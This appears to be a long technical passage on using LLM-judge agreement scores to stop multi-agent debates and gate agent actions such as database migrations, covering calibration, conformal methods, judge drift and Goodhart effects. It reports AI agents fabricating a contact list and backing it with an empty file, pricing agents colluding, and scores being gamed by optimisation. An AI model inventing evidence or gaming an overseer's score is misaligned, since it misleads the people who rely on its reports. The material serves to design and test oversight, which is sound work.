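The small sample also limits the conclusion about MMLU. The fitted curves make it almost impossible for high scores to reach a boundary, so the 99.5% figure follows mostly from the calibration. It is not separate evidence that the judge's scores were uninformative on the other 200 questions. Checking that would require comparing the scores of right and wrong answers among those questions, which should be possible because Morandi says the release includes logs for every question.

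The GSM8K curves also cause the test to treat very low agreement as evidence of consensus. The fitted curve for right answers, Beta(0.55, 0.10), rises at both ends, while the curve for wrong answers is concentrated around 0.38. A score of 0.10, which means the agents hardly agree, therefore adds +5.9 to the total, and the test declares consensus. After a single round, it would declare no consensus only for scores between roughly 0.33 and 0.42. A team using this method should plot the log-likelihood ratio and make sure that lower agreement never counts as stronger evidence of convergence.

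The published counts are also a reason for caution about the 5% error target. On GSM8K, the sequential test gave six wrong answers and declared consensus on 98% of the 200 questions, or about 196, so it must have declared consensus on at least two of the wrong answers. The target applies to debates that would still be wrong at the cap, which may not be the same six, and six is too few to estimate a rate. But the experiment provides no evidence that the test stops only 5% of wrong debates.

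### Guarantees that survive repeated checking

Statisticians can check evidence continuously without inflating the error rate by using an e-process, a running measure of evidence against a hypothesis. It works like the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 and can only place bets that are fair or unfavourable if the hypothesis is true. In that case, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks it. A system that stops when the e-process reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

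*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses e-processes to decide when to stop sampling answers from a model. It argues that Wald's guarantee was not designed for hypotheses that change with the data, as they do when a different answer takes the lead, so it keeps a separate e-process for every answer. The resulting guarantee limits the probability of certifying an answer that the model generates with probability below a chosen level, but an answer above that level can still be wrong.

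*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) applies the idea to a single model's reasoning. Its method needs no separate calibration set, which would be useful for teams with few labelled debates.

Neither method applies directly to the convergence score. The sampling method assumes independent draws with a fixed probability, but debating agents read one another's answers and revise their own. An e-process for debates would need a valid model of how the judge's scores behave while the agents have not converged, including how each score depends on earlier ones. Even then, the guarantee would cover only false declarations of convergence, and the agents could still converge on a wrong answer.

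Other guarantees have similar limits. The method in *From Debate to Decision* (2026) produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, but this guarantee holds at a round fixed in advance and does not automatically extend to adaptive stopping. There is still little research on these questions. Of the 120 core papers in the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), only 12 study uncertainty that arises or spreads through communication and consensus between agents.

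### Rules that replace the judge's number

Some systems stop without a convergence judge. Pecerskis and Smirnovs (2026), in *Mixture-of-Models*, use the agents' votes on one another's answers. Each agent has 100 points to distribute among the other agents' proposals and cannot vote for its own. The convergence score is

C = Σⱼ Σᵢ √(vᵢⱼ ÷ 100) ÷ Σⱼ √nⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is the number of points that agent j gives to proposal i, and nⱼ is the number of proposals it rates. With three agents, each rates two proposals. If every agent splits its points 50–50, C is 1. If every agent gives 100 points to one proposal and none to the other, C is 0.71. If every agent rates both proposals as poor, giving each only 10 points, C is 0.45.

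So C measures a mixture of agreement and approval. If all the agents consider the proposals bad, the score is low even though they agree. The square root also keeps C fairly high when preferences are strong, since an 89–11 split by every agent still gives 0.90. An engineer would need to know these properties before choosing a threshold.

The approval part may help C predict whether an answer is right. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the score of three smaller models after round two predicted, with an AUROC of 0.80, whether their answer at the stopping round would be correct. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so this result is based on few distinct questions.

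The stopping rule multiplies C by a curve that estimates how accuracy changes from round to round. With this rule, the smaller models were right 80.0% of the time after 3.8 rounds on average, compared with 79.2% after all seven rounds. Stopping every debate at round six would have given 82.5%, but finding the best round requires knowing the correct answers.

The adaptive rule also used correct answers, because Pecerskis and Smirnovs fitted the accuracy curve to the recorded runs. They then applied the rule to those same runs, with thresholds of 0.9 for AIME and 0.7 for programming problems. The rule could perform worse on new questions.

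In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) look for stability in the agents' verdicts. Seven agents debate questions such as which of two responses is better. After each round, the method counts how many agents are right on each question and fits a distribution to these counts. It then computes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between this round's cumulative distribution and the previous round's. The debates stop when this gap has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

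Counting correct verdicts requires an answer key. The method also chooses one stopping round for a whole dataset, so a team can use it to set a fixed length for future debates but not to decide when to stop a particular debate. Accuracy at the chosen round was within about one percentage point of accuracy after ten rounds. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the method ran for four to eight rounds and did at most 0.6 points better than a fixed three-round debate, a difference smaller than the standard errors.

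The experiments illustrate how stability differs from correctness. By the second round on one benchmark, either all seven agents were correct or none were in most debates, and this distribution had nearly settled. Some groups had agreed unanimously on the wrong answer.

A simpler rule, used in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to accept an answer only after enough agents have supported it for a set number of consecutive rounds. In one of the paper's examples, three agents first answer 17, 17 and 13. After reading the others' reasoning, one agent changes from 17 to 13, which is correct and now has the majority. A system that accepted the first majority would have returned 17.

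On GSM8K, accepting the first majority gave 85% accuracy, while requiring it to last for two rounds gave about 98%. Waiting for three or four rounds took longer and did not improve accuracy further. The benefit probably depends on how good the first answers are, since a single vote among Morandi's stronger models already got 99.0% on GSM8K. On olympiad problems with five models, requiring all five to agree was no more accurate than requiring three, and it took 26% longer.

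Ruan and colleagues prove that answer quality never falls from one round to the next, assuming that an agent's revised answer is always at least as good as the best answer it has read. Their own data do not fully support this assumption. On AIME problems, a small Llama model improved from 3% to 54.4% after reading DeepSeek-R1's answers, but this was still below DeepSeek-R1's own 70%. In Hao and colleagues' experiments, described above, agents often replaced right answers with wrong ones after reading their peers' answers. The rule can filter out brief majorities, but a shared mistake may therefore last as many rounds as the system requires.

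*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide whether a debate should continue or stop, and then to give the final answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the debating model, the complete system scored 67.2% on MMLU. Accuracy was 62.2% when the trained model only decided when to stop and an ordinary language-model judge chose the answer. Across five benchmarks, this stopping-only version matched the complete system on one and scored 2.2 to 5.2 points lower on the other four. Much of the improvement therefore depended on how the system chose an answer after the debate ended.

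## Using the score as a measure of risk

Acting on the score requires knowing what could go wrong and how much harm would follow. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) uses the usual definition of risk, which depends on how likely a harm is and how severe its consequences would be. The framework, written at the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, allows a higher failure rate where the possible harm is minor.

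### Likelihood and harm

For an action that can fail in several ways, a common summary of risk is the expected loss:

risk = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Here p is the probability of each failure and h is the harm it would cause.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the billing job still needs the column. On the test copy, the mistake takes two hours to fix. On the live database, the repair time depends on last night's backup. Restoring a good backup takes 20 hours, but there is a 5% chance that the backup is unusable and the data would take 3,600 hours to rebuild. The average repair time is 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 3,600 = 199 hours, close to the 200 hours assumed earlier.

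| Action | Convergence score | Chance of a fault | Average harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate the test copy | 0.9 | 10% | 2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Migrate the live database, backup untested | 0.9 | 10% | 199 hours | 19.9 hours |
| Migrate the live database, backup tested | 0.9 | 10% | 20 hours | 2 hours |

Testing the backup cuts the expected loss on the live database by 90% without making the agents any more likely to be right. Expected loss also doesn't show how large a single loss could be. With an untested backup, there is a 1-in-200 chance of losing 3,600 hours of work, which a small company might refuse to accept whatever the average loss.

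Backups cannot undo every kind of harm. If the billing job sends customers wrong invoices, the company can restore its database but cannot take the invoices back. Reid and colleagues treat this as a separate risk factor, because an organisation needs the other party's cooperation, or a legal process, to undo a commitment it has made to an outside party.

They suggest that an automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while a human should review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. A convergence score is somewhat relevant to confidence, but not to whether an action is high-impact, irreversible, external or novel.

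### Failures that leave no disagreement

The framework also describes several ways a group of agents can fail even when they all agree. The table applies five of them to the migration.

| Failure | What could happen in the migration |
|---|---|
| False consensus | All three agents rely on the same old documentation. |
| Cascading error | An earlier agent lists the programs that use the column and omits the billing job. The three agents accept the list. |
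| Shared-understanding drift | Over several weeks, the agents start calling a script "tested" when they have only read it. |
| Miscommunication between organisations | A supplier's agent uses "archived" to mean "deleted", while the company's agents take it to mean "moved to storage". |
| Evaluator false consensus | The judge overlooks the same missing check as the agents. |

Reid and colleagues illustrate drift with a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share chats and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed, and the group searched for it over four days, even though people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A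 judge scoring whether the agents agreed that the list was real could correctly have given a high score.

In a market, convergence can itself be the harm. Pricing agents can settle on high prices by watching one another, without exchanging messages. The framework cites a study of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms that were not language models.

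Agents can also agree on the right answer and still do damage, for example by revealing one client's data to another. The framework does not estimate how often these failures occur, so it cannot show how many a convergence score would miss, although counts do exist for false consensus.

### How many errors a perfect disagreement alarm could catch

In *From Debate to Decision*, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro, each with up to ten possible answers. After four rounds, the 4,158 test cases had ended as follows:

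- 3,434 in unanimous agreement on the correct answer;
- 586 in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer;
- 138 without unanimous agreement.

An alarm that sounds exactly when the final answers differ would catch at most 19% of errors. It would let through 4,020 cases, of which 586 (14.6%) are wrong, and flag the other 138. If all 138 would have led to a wrong answer, the alarm would catch 138 of 724 errors.

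Realistically, the alarm would catch a smaller share of errors, about 12%. The final-round accuracies for the eight subjects imply about 663 errors in total, of which about 77 are in the disputed cases. Knowing that the agents agreed lowers the expected error rate only from 15.9% to 14.6%.

The experiment included three other tests, one of which used a second team with Amazon Nova Pro in place of Qwen. The same calculation gives similar limits for all three.

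| Test | Cases | Wrong consensus | No consensus | Most errors the alarm could catch | Unanimous answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, eight subjects | 4,158 | 586 | 138 | 19% | 14.6% |
| MMLU-Pro, five subjects, second team | 2,928 | 424 | 83 | 16% | 14.9% |
| LogiQA (logical reasoning) | 4,339 | 1,042 | 158 | 13% | 24.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 273 | 63 | 20 | 24% | 24.9% |

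These limits hold for these agents, these exam questions and four or five rounds of debate. Stronger models, or agents that argue longer before they agree, would give different numbers. The limits also apply only to disagreement between final answers. A judge that detected contradictory reasons behind a unanimous vote, as in the second migration debate above, could catch more.

Much of the initial disagreement disappeared during the debate. The agents disagreed in the first round on 1,963 of the MMLU-Pro cases, and in 469 of these (23.9%) they ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer, more than half the time after a single exchange. The other 117 cases of wrong consensus came from the 2,195 in which the agents agreed from the start, a rate of 5.3%. Agreement before the discussion was therefore much better evidence of a correct answer than agreement reached during it.

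Unanimous answers were also wrong more often in law (32%) than in mathematics (5%), but a threshold on agreement would treat the two the same.

### From stated probabilities to a set of answers

*From Debate to Decision* proposes an alternative called Conformal Social Choice, which works in four steps.

First, each agent states a probability for every possible answer, instead of just choosing one. Second, the system averages these probabilities across the agents:

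P(y) = (π₁(y) + π₂(y) + π₃(y)) ÷ 3

Here πᵢ(y) is the probability that agent i gives to answer y.

Third, the system fits a threshold on n labelled cases. For each case it computes s = 1 − P(correct answer), which is large when the agents gave the correct answer little probability. It sorts these values and takes the one in position k, where

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

and α is the accepted rate of misses, such as 0.05. The value in that position is q.

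Fourth, for a new case, the system keeps every answer with P(y) ≥ 1 − q. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, it sends them to a human. If none remain, it sends the case to full manual review.

If the new case comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α. This is because the new case's s is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is among the k lowest with probability at least k ÷ (n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Whenever it is among the k lowest, the correct answer stays in the set. The guarantee holds even if the agents' probabilities are badly calibrated, although bad probabilities make the sets larger.

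Suppose the three migration agents give "safe" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. The average is 0.90, which leaves 0.10 for "unsafe". If the fitted threshold 1 − q is 0.05, both answers meet it, so an engineer has to decide. If the threshold is 0.26, only "safe" meets it, and the migration runs. Both values are realistic, since the final thresholds at α = 0.05 ranged from 0.003 in law to 0.26 in mathematics.

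### What the sets catch

With α = 0.05, the final sets contained more than one answer in 81.9% of the wrong-consensus cases and 31.9% of the correct ones. That makes 480 useful escalations and about 1,095 needless ones. About 4.3% of the unanimous cases that the method did not escalate were wrong, compared with 14.6% of all unanimous cases.

Whether this improvement changes a decision depends on the harm a failure would do. Suppose the same rates applied to migrations and a check took one hour. About 30% of flagged cases would be wrong, so checking one would be worthwhile if a failure would take up more than about 3.3 hours. Only 4.3% of unflagged cases would be wrong, which raises that threshold to about 23 hours. The flag would therefore affect the decision only for actions between those limits. The test copy, at two hours, would not be worth checking even when flagged, while the live database,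 at 200 hours, would be worth checking even when not flagged.

Needless escalations can also make reviewers less careful. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. With seven out of ten flags false, a reviewer could easily start approving the real errors too. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing the agents when the limit is exceeded.

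The method's performance varied widely by subject, which the overall figures don't show. In law, it flagged 97.5% of wrong consensus but also 95.9% of correct consensus, so it sent nearly everything to a human. In mathematics, it flagged only 4 of 35 wrong-consensus cases. The method could meet its target while missing most of the errors, because the guarantee allows the correct answer to be missing from 5% of the sets and the agents were wrong on only about 6% of the mathematics questions.

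A stricter target does not solve this problem. With α = 0.01, the average set was larger after the final round than before the debate in every subject, and it contained more than seven answers in seven of the eight. Debate had made the agents more confident even when they were wrong, so the correct answer sometimes had almost no probability left. To include it 99% of the time, the method had to keep nearly every answer.

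Simpler rules did almost as well. Entropy in the table is the measure described earlier, applied to the average probabilities. The last row follows from the paper's counts but is not part of its comparison.

| Reason for escalating | Wrong consensus flagged | Correct consensus flagged |
|---|---|---|
| More than one answer survives | 81.9% | 31.9% |
| Top answer's average probability is below 0.95 | 79.4% | 26.8% |
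| Top answer's average probability is below a fitted threshold | 79.7% | 33.5% |
| Entropy is above a fitted threshold | 80.0% | 35.1% |
| Agents disagreed in the first round | 80.0% | 39% to 44% |

The fixed threshold of 0.95 needs no labelled cases. It missed about 15 more errors than the conformal sets but made about 175 fewer needless escalations. The first-round rule needs only the answers the agents gave before the discussion, with no labels or stated probabilities.

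The conformal method adds the guarantee and a list of plausible answers for the reviewer. The list helps when there are ten options, but an engineer learns little from a list that contains both "safe" and "unsafe".

The guarantee limits how often the correct answer is missing from the set, averaged over all cases, but not how often the system acts wrongly. If the system acts on the 40 of 100 sets that contain a single answer, and all five permitted misses fall among them, 12.5% of its actions are wrong. The guarantee also does not cover adaptive stopping. The 81.9% describes only the final round, and a system that stopped early might already have acted on some of those cases.

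The method needs labelled cases from the same kind of work, with separate thresholds for each subject and round. It cannot exclude any answer until it has at least 19 labelled cases at α = 0.05, or 199 at α = 0.005. Even with enough cases, the sets may contain the correct answer less often than intended. With the second team of agents, the physics sets contained it 90.5% to 92.6% of the time, against a target of 95%.

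### A budget for wrong actions

Wang and colleagues presented their Budgeted Act-or-Defer method at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The work shares several authors, all three agents and its MMLU-Pro subjects with *From Debate to Decision*, so the two are not independent evidence. Budgeted Act-or-Defer differs in two ways that matter for measuring risk: the user sets a limit on wrong actions, and the guarantee remains valid when the system chooses its own stopping round.

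The user first chooses a budget β, the largest acceptable probability that the system acts and is wrong. Wang and colleagues divide it into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε

δ covers the chance that the calibration data are misleading, ε covers information lost when the system summarises the debate, and α is what remains for ordinary errors. In the experiments, δ was 0.03 and ε was 0.02.

After each round, the system summarises the debate in two numbers, the average probability of the leading answer and its lead over the second. It finds the k labelled debates with the most similar numbers, and calculates a lower bound on the chance that the current answer is right:

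L = (share of the k debates that were right) − b − √(ln(T·m ÷ δ) ÷ 2k)

The term b allows for differences between those debates and the current one. The last term allows for chance, given T rounds and m candidate values of k. The system uses whichever k gives the highest bound and acts when L is at least 1 − α.

Suppose 480 of the 512 most similar debates ended in the right answer and b is 0.05. With four rounds and three values of k, the last term is 0.076, so L = 0.94 − 0.05 − 0.076, or about 0.81. With β = 0.38, the system acts if L is at least 0.67, so it goes ahead. With β = 0.15, L must be at least 0.90, so the system defers to a human.

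The first of these budgets, used for MMLU-Pro, is very loose. The agents' final answers were wrong only 16% of the time, so a system that acted on all of them would also have stayed within the 38% limit. The method did much better than its guarantee, acting on 71.1% of cases and getting 93.9% of those right, whereas acting on consensus gave 84.5% accuracy.

Wang and colleagues emphasise that wrong actions used only 9% to 12% of the budget on the four benchmarks where the method worked well. This is unsurprising, because they had selected each budget on training data so that wrong actions would use no more than 10% of it. In a more informative test, with a budget of 0.15, the system acted on 29.8% of the MMLU-Pro cases. Its wrong actions came to 0.6% of all cases, or about 2% of those it acted on.

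As with the conformal sets, simpler rules could match the results. With a threshold tuned to act on the same share of MMLU-Pro cases, a plain confidence rule was right 93.8% of the time and a trained classifier was right 94.2% of the time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and present their contribution as a way to turn a declared budget into a rule before deployment.

The company can take harm into account by setting a smaller budget β for the live database than for the test copy. But the system can't meet small budgets with these settings. Even if all 512 similar debates were right and b were zero, L could not exceed 0.924, so the system would never act with a budget below about 13%. Reducing the last term to 0.005, the error limit for the live database, would take about 120,000 similar debates. With the tighter formula in the appendix, it would still take about 3,000, all of them right.

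Calibration also takes many model calls: roughly 50,000 for MMLU-Pro, where three agents debated about 4,150 labelled questions over four rounds. The guarantee also depends on assumptions that the tests can provide evidence against but cannot prove, including that debates with similar summaries have similar chances of being right.

The appendix describes the probabilities as vote shares, but the experiments presumably used probabilities that the agents stated. With three agents, a vote share of at least 0.90 would mean unanimity, yet on LogiQA the rule that required 0.90 acted on 33% of cases, while the consensus rule acted on 94%. The difference matters to anyone who copies the method, because vote shares would fail to detect when agents agree on a wrong answer, just as an agreement score does.

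### Token probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to each token as it writes. These probabilities provide another way to measure an agent's confidence, without asking the agent. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok et al., 2026) tested whether they reveal bad reasoning in debates about essay scores. A Constructor agent argued for a range of scores, and an Auditor agent looked for weaknesses in the argument. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini. A separate judge, GPT-5-mini, rated the reasoning and flagged critical failures such as invented evidence or major contradictions.

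Confidence measures based on token probabilities detected these failures much less well for the Auditor, whose job was to object (AUROC 0.634), than for the Constructor (AUROC 0.804). In the migration debate, the agent in the Auditor's role raised the billing job.

These figures do not show that token probabilities predict wrong answers, because the judge decided what counted as a failure, and Keramati and colleagues have not yet reported how the signal relates to the correct essay scores. They also tried many versions of the measure, over different parts of each response, and reported the strongest results, so the figures are probably optimistic. The experiment covered one task and one family of models.

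Token probabilities require no extra model call, but many commercial models do not supply them. They depend on wording as well as content, so an agent can give high probability to every token of a familiar sentence such as "no other program uses this column", whether or not the sentence is true.

### Errors that all these signals miss

Stated probabilities and token probabilities can reveal doubt that a final vote does not show and a convergence score may miss, but they cannot reveal a mistake that no agent doubts. If all three agents rely on documentation that omits the billing job, each may give "safe" a probability of 0.98. The average is then also 0.98, the token probabilities may be high, and similar past debates may mostly have ended well. Combining these signals would not help much, for the same reason that correlated errors weaken a vote.

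All of these numbers also describe the agents rather than the database, so the backup could become corrupted overnight without changing any of them. They don't measure harm either, so someone has to estimate it separately for each kind of action.

Finally, the two calibrated methods have so far been tested only on multiple-choice questions. A free-text migration plan has no fixed list of answers to assign probabilities to.

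### The best case for the score as one input

A convergence score is most useful for free text, because a judge can take account of conditions without a list of options. If the judge also names an unresolved condition, the engineer knows what to look at first.

A low score is also a better guide to risk than a high one. In the MMLU-Pro debates, about 56% of the answers were wrong when the agents still disagreed at the end, compared with 14.6% when they agreed. Escalating every disputed case would have meant human review of only 138 of 4,158 cases, and more than half of those reviews would have been useful. A threshold on average probability would probably flag most of the same cases, since the average falls when agents split. But that threshold may not be available when the agents answer in free text.

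These results support using a low score to send a case to a human or move it up the queue, but a high score should not cancel a check that the action itself requires. The migration system could first check whether the action is reversible. On the test copy, it could end the debate and run the script if the score is high. On the live database, it would require a tested backup and a review of the billing job's code, whatever the score. A score of 0.4 would still be useful there as a signal that the engineer should read the agents' arguments before starting either check.

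## How scores drift and how they are gamed

A threshold of 0.85 that worked in January will still work in June only if the judge scores debates the same way and the agents face the same kind of task. Either can drift, meaning it changes without anyone trying to alter the score. The score can also become unreliable when a person, an agent or an automated search tries to raise it.

### A new judge model

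Replacing the judge causes the most abrupt drift. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested five replacements on practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1,000. All five shifted the average score. The table converts these shifts to a scale from 0 to 1. Its last column shows the old score that would become 0.85 if replacing a convergence judge shifted every score by the same amount.

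| Replacement | Average shift | Old score that now becomes 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +0.045 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.133 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −0.019 | 0.87 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +0.125 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −0.071 | 0.92 |

These figures come from essays rather than debates, so they only suggest how large a shift can be. After a change like the one between the Nova models, the first migration debate would score 0.875 instead of 0.75, and the migration would run. After a change like the one from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, almost no debate would pass. The engineers would soon notice the second problem because they would have more cases to review, but they might not notice the first until something broke.

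Besides shifting every score, replacing the judge can change how items rank or give nearly all of them the same score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared old and new versions of three open-weight judges on several hundred machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, mainly because its scores were higher overall. Gemma 4 ranked many proposals differently from Gemma 3. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a convergence judge did that, a fixed threshold of 0.85 would pass nearly every debate or nearly none, depending on whether the common score was above or below it.

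Reading Mistral's explanations would not have revealed the problem, because the model still wrote a specific justification for each proposal. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it separated sound proposals from flawed ones at least as well as its predecessor. The failure also depended on the task, since the model still gave useful scores to code. Teams therefore have to test a new judge on their own debates.

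### New instructions and changing criteria

Editing the judge's instructions can have a larger effect than replacing the model. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, measured both on two collections of text with nine scoring criteria in total. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash changed each criterion's average by at most 0.072 on a 0-to-1 scale. Telling the original model to grade more strictly, for example by choosing the lower grade when torn, lowered eight of the nine averages by 0.04 to 0.23. A drop of 0.10 would lower a convergence score from 0.90 to 0.80 and send the debate to another round.

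Rewording a rubric can change how strict judges are relative to one another, even when the meaning stays the same. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the Portuguese essay rubric, the judges kept nearly the same order from most to least strict (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but the order changed much more with the English rubric (0.56). Han and Kim's study of rubric clarification showed that an edit can also make judges agree with one another without bringing them closer to human judgments.

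People's criteria also change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term "criteria drift" for this, based on a study of people grading language model outputs. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but could only say what their criteria were after grading some. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people revised their criteria, and raised the question of how much of this was a real change of mind and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they had seen.

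This affects the labels used to fit the threshold. An engineer might begin by labelling debates as "agreed" whenever the votes match. After 30 debates, the engineer sees one in which a condition about a backup was not accepted, and decides that conditions count too. A threshold of 0.85 fitted to all the labels would then be based on two definitions of agreement. The engineer should finish the set, write down the final definition and relabel the first 30 debates without looking at the old labels. One participant in the 2024 study gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so consistent labels don't always reflect what the labeller thinks.

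### New tasks and longer transcripts

A threshold can become less safe even if the judge and the criteria stay the same. Suppose the threshold is 0.85, and the judge passes 90% of debates that end in a right answer and 40% of those that end in a wrong one. When the agents are wrong on 5% of migrations, only 2.3% of the migrations that pass are faulty. The company then moves on to harder migrations, and the agents are wrong on 20% of them. Now 10% of the migrations that pass are faulty. The share of debates that pass falls only from 87.5% to 80%, which an engineer could easily overlook.

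Transcripts can also grow over time, as a team adds agents or switches to wordier models. If judges of agreement share the preference for long texts described earlier, this growth alone could lift a debate's score from 0.75 past the 0.85 threshold. Long texts also make details easier to miss. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang et al., 2026) cites evidence that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information near either end, so a judge could overlook an objection from the fourth of eight rounds and score the debate too high. Showing the judge only the latest positions avoids most of both problems, provided the positions themselves do not get longer.

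### A frozen reference set

A team can detect changes in the judge by keeping a fixed set of labelled debates and scoring them again whenever something changes.

1. Save 100 to 200 real debates exactly as the judge read them. People then label whether the agents agreed and whether the answer was right. The set should contain extra cases of wrong consensus, because a random sample would have few.
2. Score every debate twice with the current judge. The difference between the two runs shows how much the scores vary when nothing has changed.
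3. Score the whole set again before changing the judge model, the rubric, the prompt or the code that reads the reply. Repeat this on a schedule as well, in case the provider changes the model without saying so.
4. Compare the old and new scores. Look at the spread first, then the ranking, then the number of debates on each side of 0.85. Count right consensus, wrong consensus and disagreement separately.
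5. Keep the threshold, refit it or withdraw it.

Zhang and Yang propose rules for the last step. If more than half the scores fall on one value, the team should not use the new judge. If the ranking has changed more than it does between two runs of the same judge, no conversion formula can recover the new scores from the old ones, so the team should rescore its past debates or keep the old judge. If only the level has moved, refitting is reasonable. Zhang and Yang chose the cut-offs after seeing most of their data, although the rules also gave sensible results on two later pairs of commercial models.

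Refitting often helps less than a team might hope. With Nova Lite as the judge and a pass mark of 600, the pass or fail result disagreed with the human marks for 57% of Sunkavalli's essays. Correcting the judge's average with 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 26%. If no threshold keeps enough wrong answers out, the system should stop acting on the score and send the cases to a human.

The team should refit the threshold on one half of the reference set and measure errors on the other, since a threshold usually looks best on the cases used to choose it. It should also save the old judge's scores in case the provider retires the model, which is how Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

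The number of debates the set needs depends on what the team wants to detect. Rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of Sunkavalli's five shifts, while the smallest required about 100. Estimating error rates at the threshold takes more debates. If none of 30 wrong-consensus debates passes, the true pass rate for such debates could still be as high as about 10%.

A small set can also misrepresent the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of Zhang and Yang's 48 reference proposals crossed the cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger pool. Refitting on the 48 proposals reduced the larger pool's share to 19%.

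Li's system checks the judge continuously by mixing human-labelled items into the stream of new ones and accumulating evidence with an e-process. Because the labelled items never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 labelled items and one rescored at every fifth position, the system detected the new Gemini model in all 60 simulated streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 items and one rescored at every twentieth position, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 on each dataset. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every score, instead of using the e-process, raised a false alarm in at least two-thirds of the streams where nothing had changed.

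However, continuous checking is much slower than rescoring the whole reference set, which takes one afternoon. Li's system typically needed about 500 new items to detect the Gemini change, so a company with ten migrations a week would wait almost a year.

The frozen set cannot detect a change in the tasks, because its own tasks never change. The team has to keep labelling a sample of new debates, including some that passed the threshold, to detect such a change.

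### When a stable average hides a change

The average score and the share of debates that pass can both stay the same while the system becomes much less safe, yet many teams would watch only these two numbers. Suppose the reference set contains 100 debates that reached consensus, 85 on a right answer and 15 on a wrong one.

| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, right consensus | 0.90 | 0.87 |
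| Average score, wrong consensus | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Average score, all debates | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Right consensus that passes | 75 of 85 | 66 of 85 |
| Wrong consensus that passes | 3 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Passing debates that are wrong | 3.8% | 15.4% |

The new judge scores the large group slightly lower and the small group much higher, so the two changes cancel out in the average. The rarer wrong consensus is, the less a change in its scores moves the average. If it made up 3% of debates, raising all of those scores by 0.20 would lift the overall average by 0.006.

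Zhang and Yang found a real case of such cancellation. Across their main pool of proposals, Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.11 standard deviations, a difference that could be chance. But it was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. This was an improvement, because Gemma 3 had scored flawed proposals too generously, but a change for the worse could have produced the same overall average.

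Li found that monitoring the overall average never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the items. Tracking each topic separately did detect such declines. For migrations, a team could track scores separately for the live database and test copies, and for deletions and additions.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen to a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal. A convergence score may be a proxy for real agreement or for a right answer.

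In the regressional form, choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a company tests many team designs, each with its own roles and prompts, and keeps the one with the highest convergence score. If scores and errors are normally distributed, the winner's expected true convergence is

expected true value = average + reliability × (score − average)

Suppose the designs average 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the winner scores 0.86, 2 standard deviations above average. With a reliability of 0.6, its expected true convergence is 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.16, or about 0.80, which is only 1.2 standard deviations above average. The winner's score clears the threshold of 0.85, but the design would probably fall short on new debates. Testing it again on new debates gives a fair estimate of its true convergence.

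The calculation is too optimistic if the judge occasionally makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect of heavy optimisation depends on how common extreme gaps between proxy and goal are. Depending on how these gaps are distributed, optimising the proxy further may stop advancing the goal or may set it back. For instance, if a judge gave 1.00 to three empty replies, a wide enough search could select a design whose agents return empty replies.

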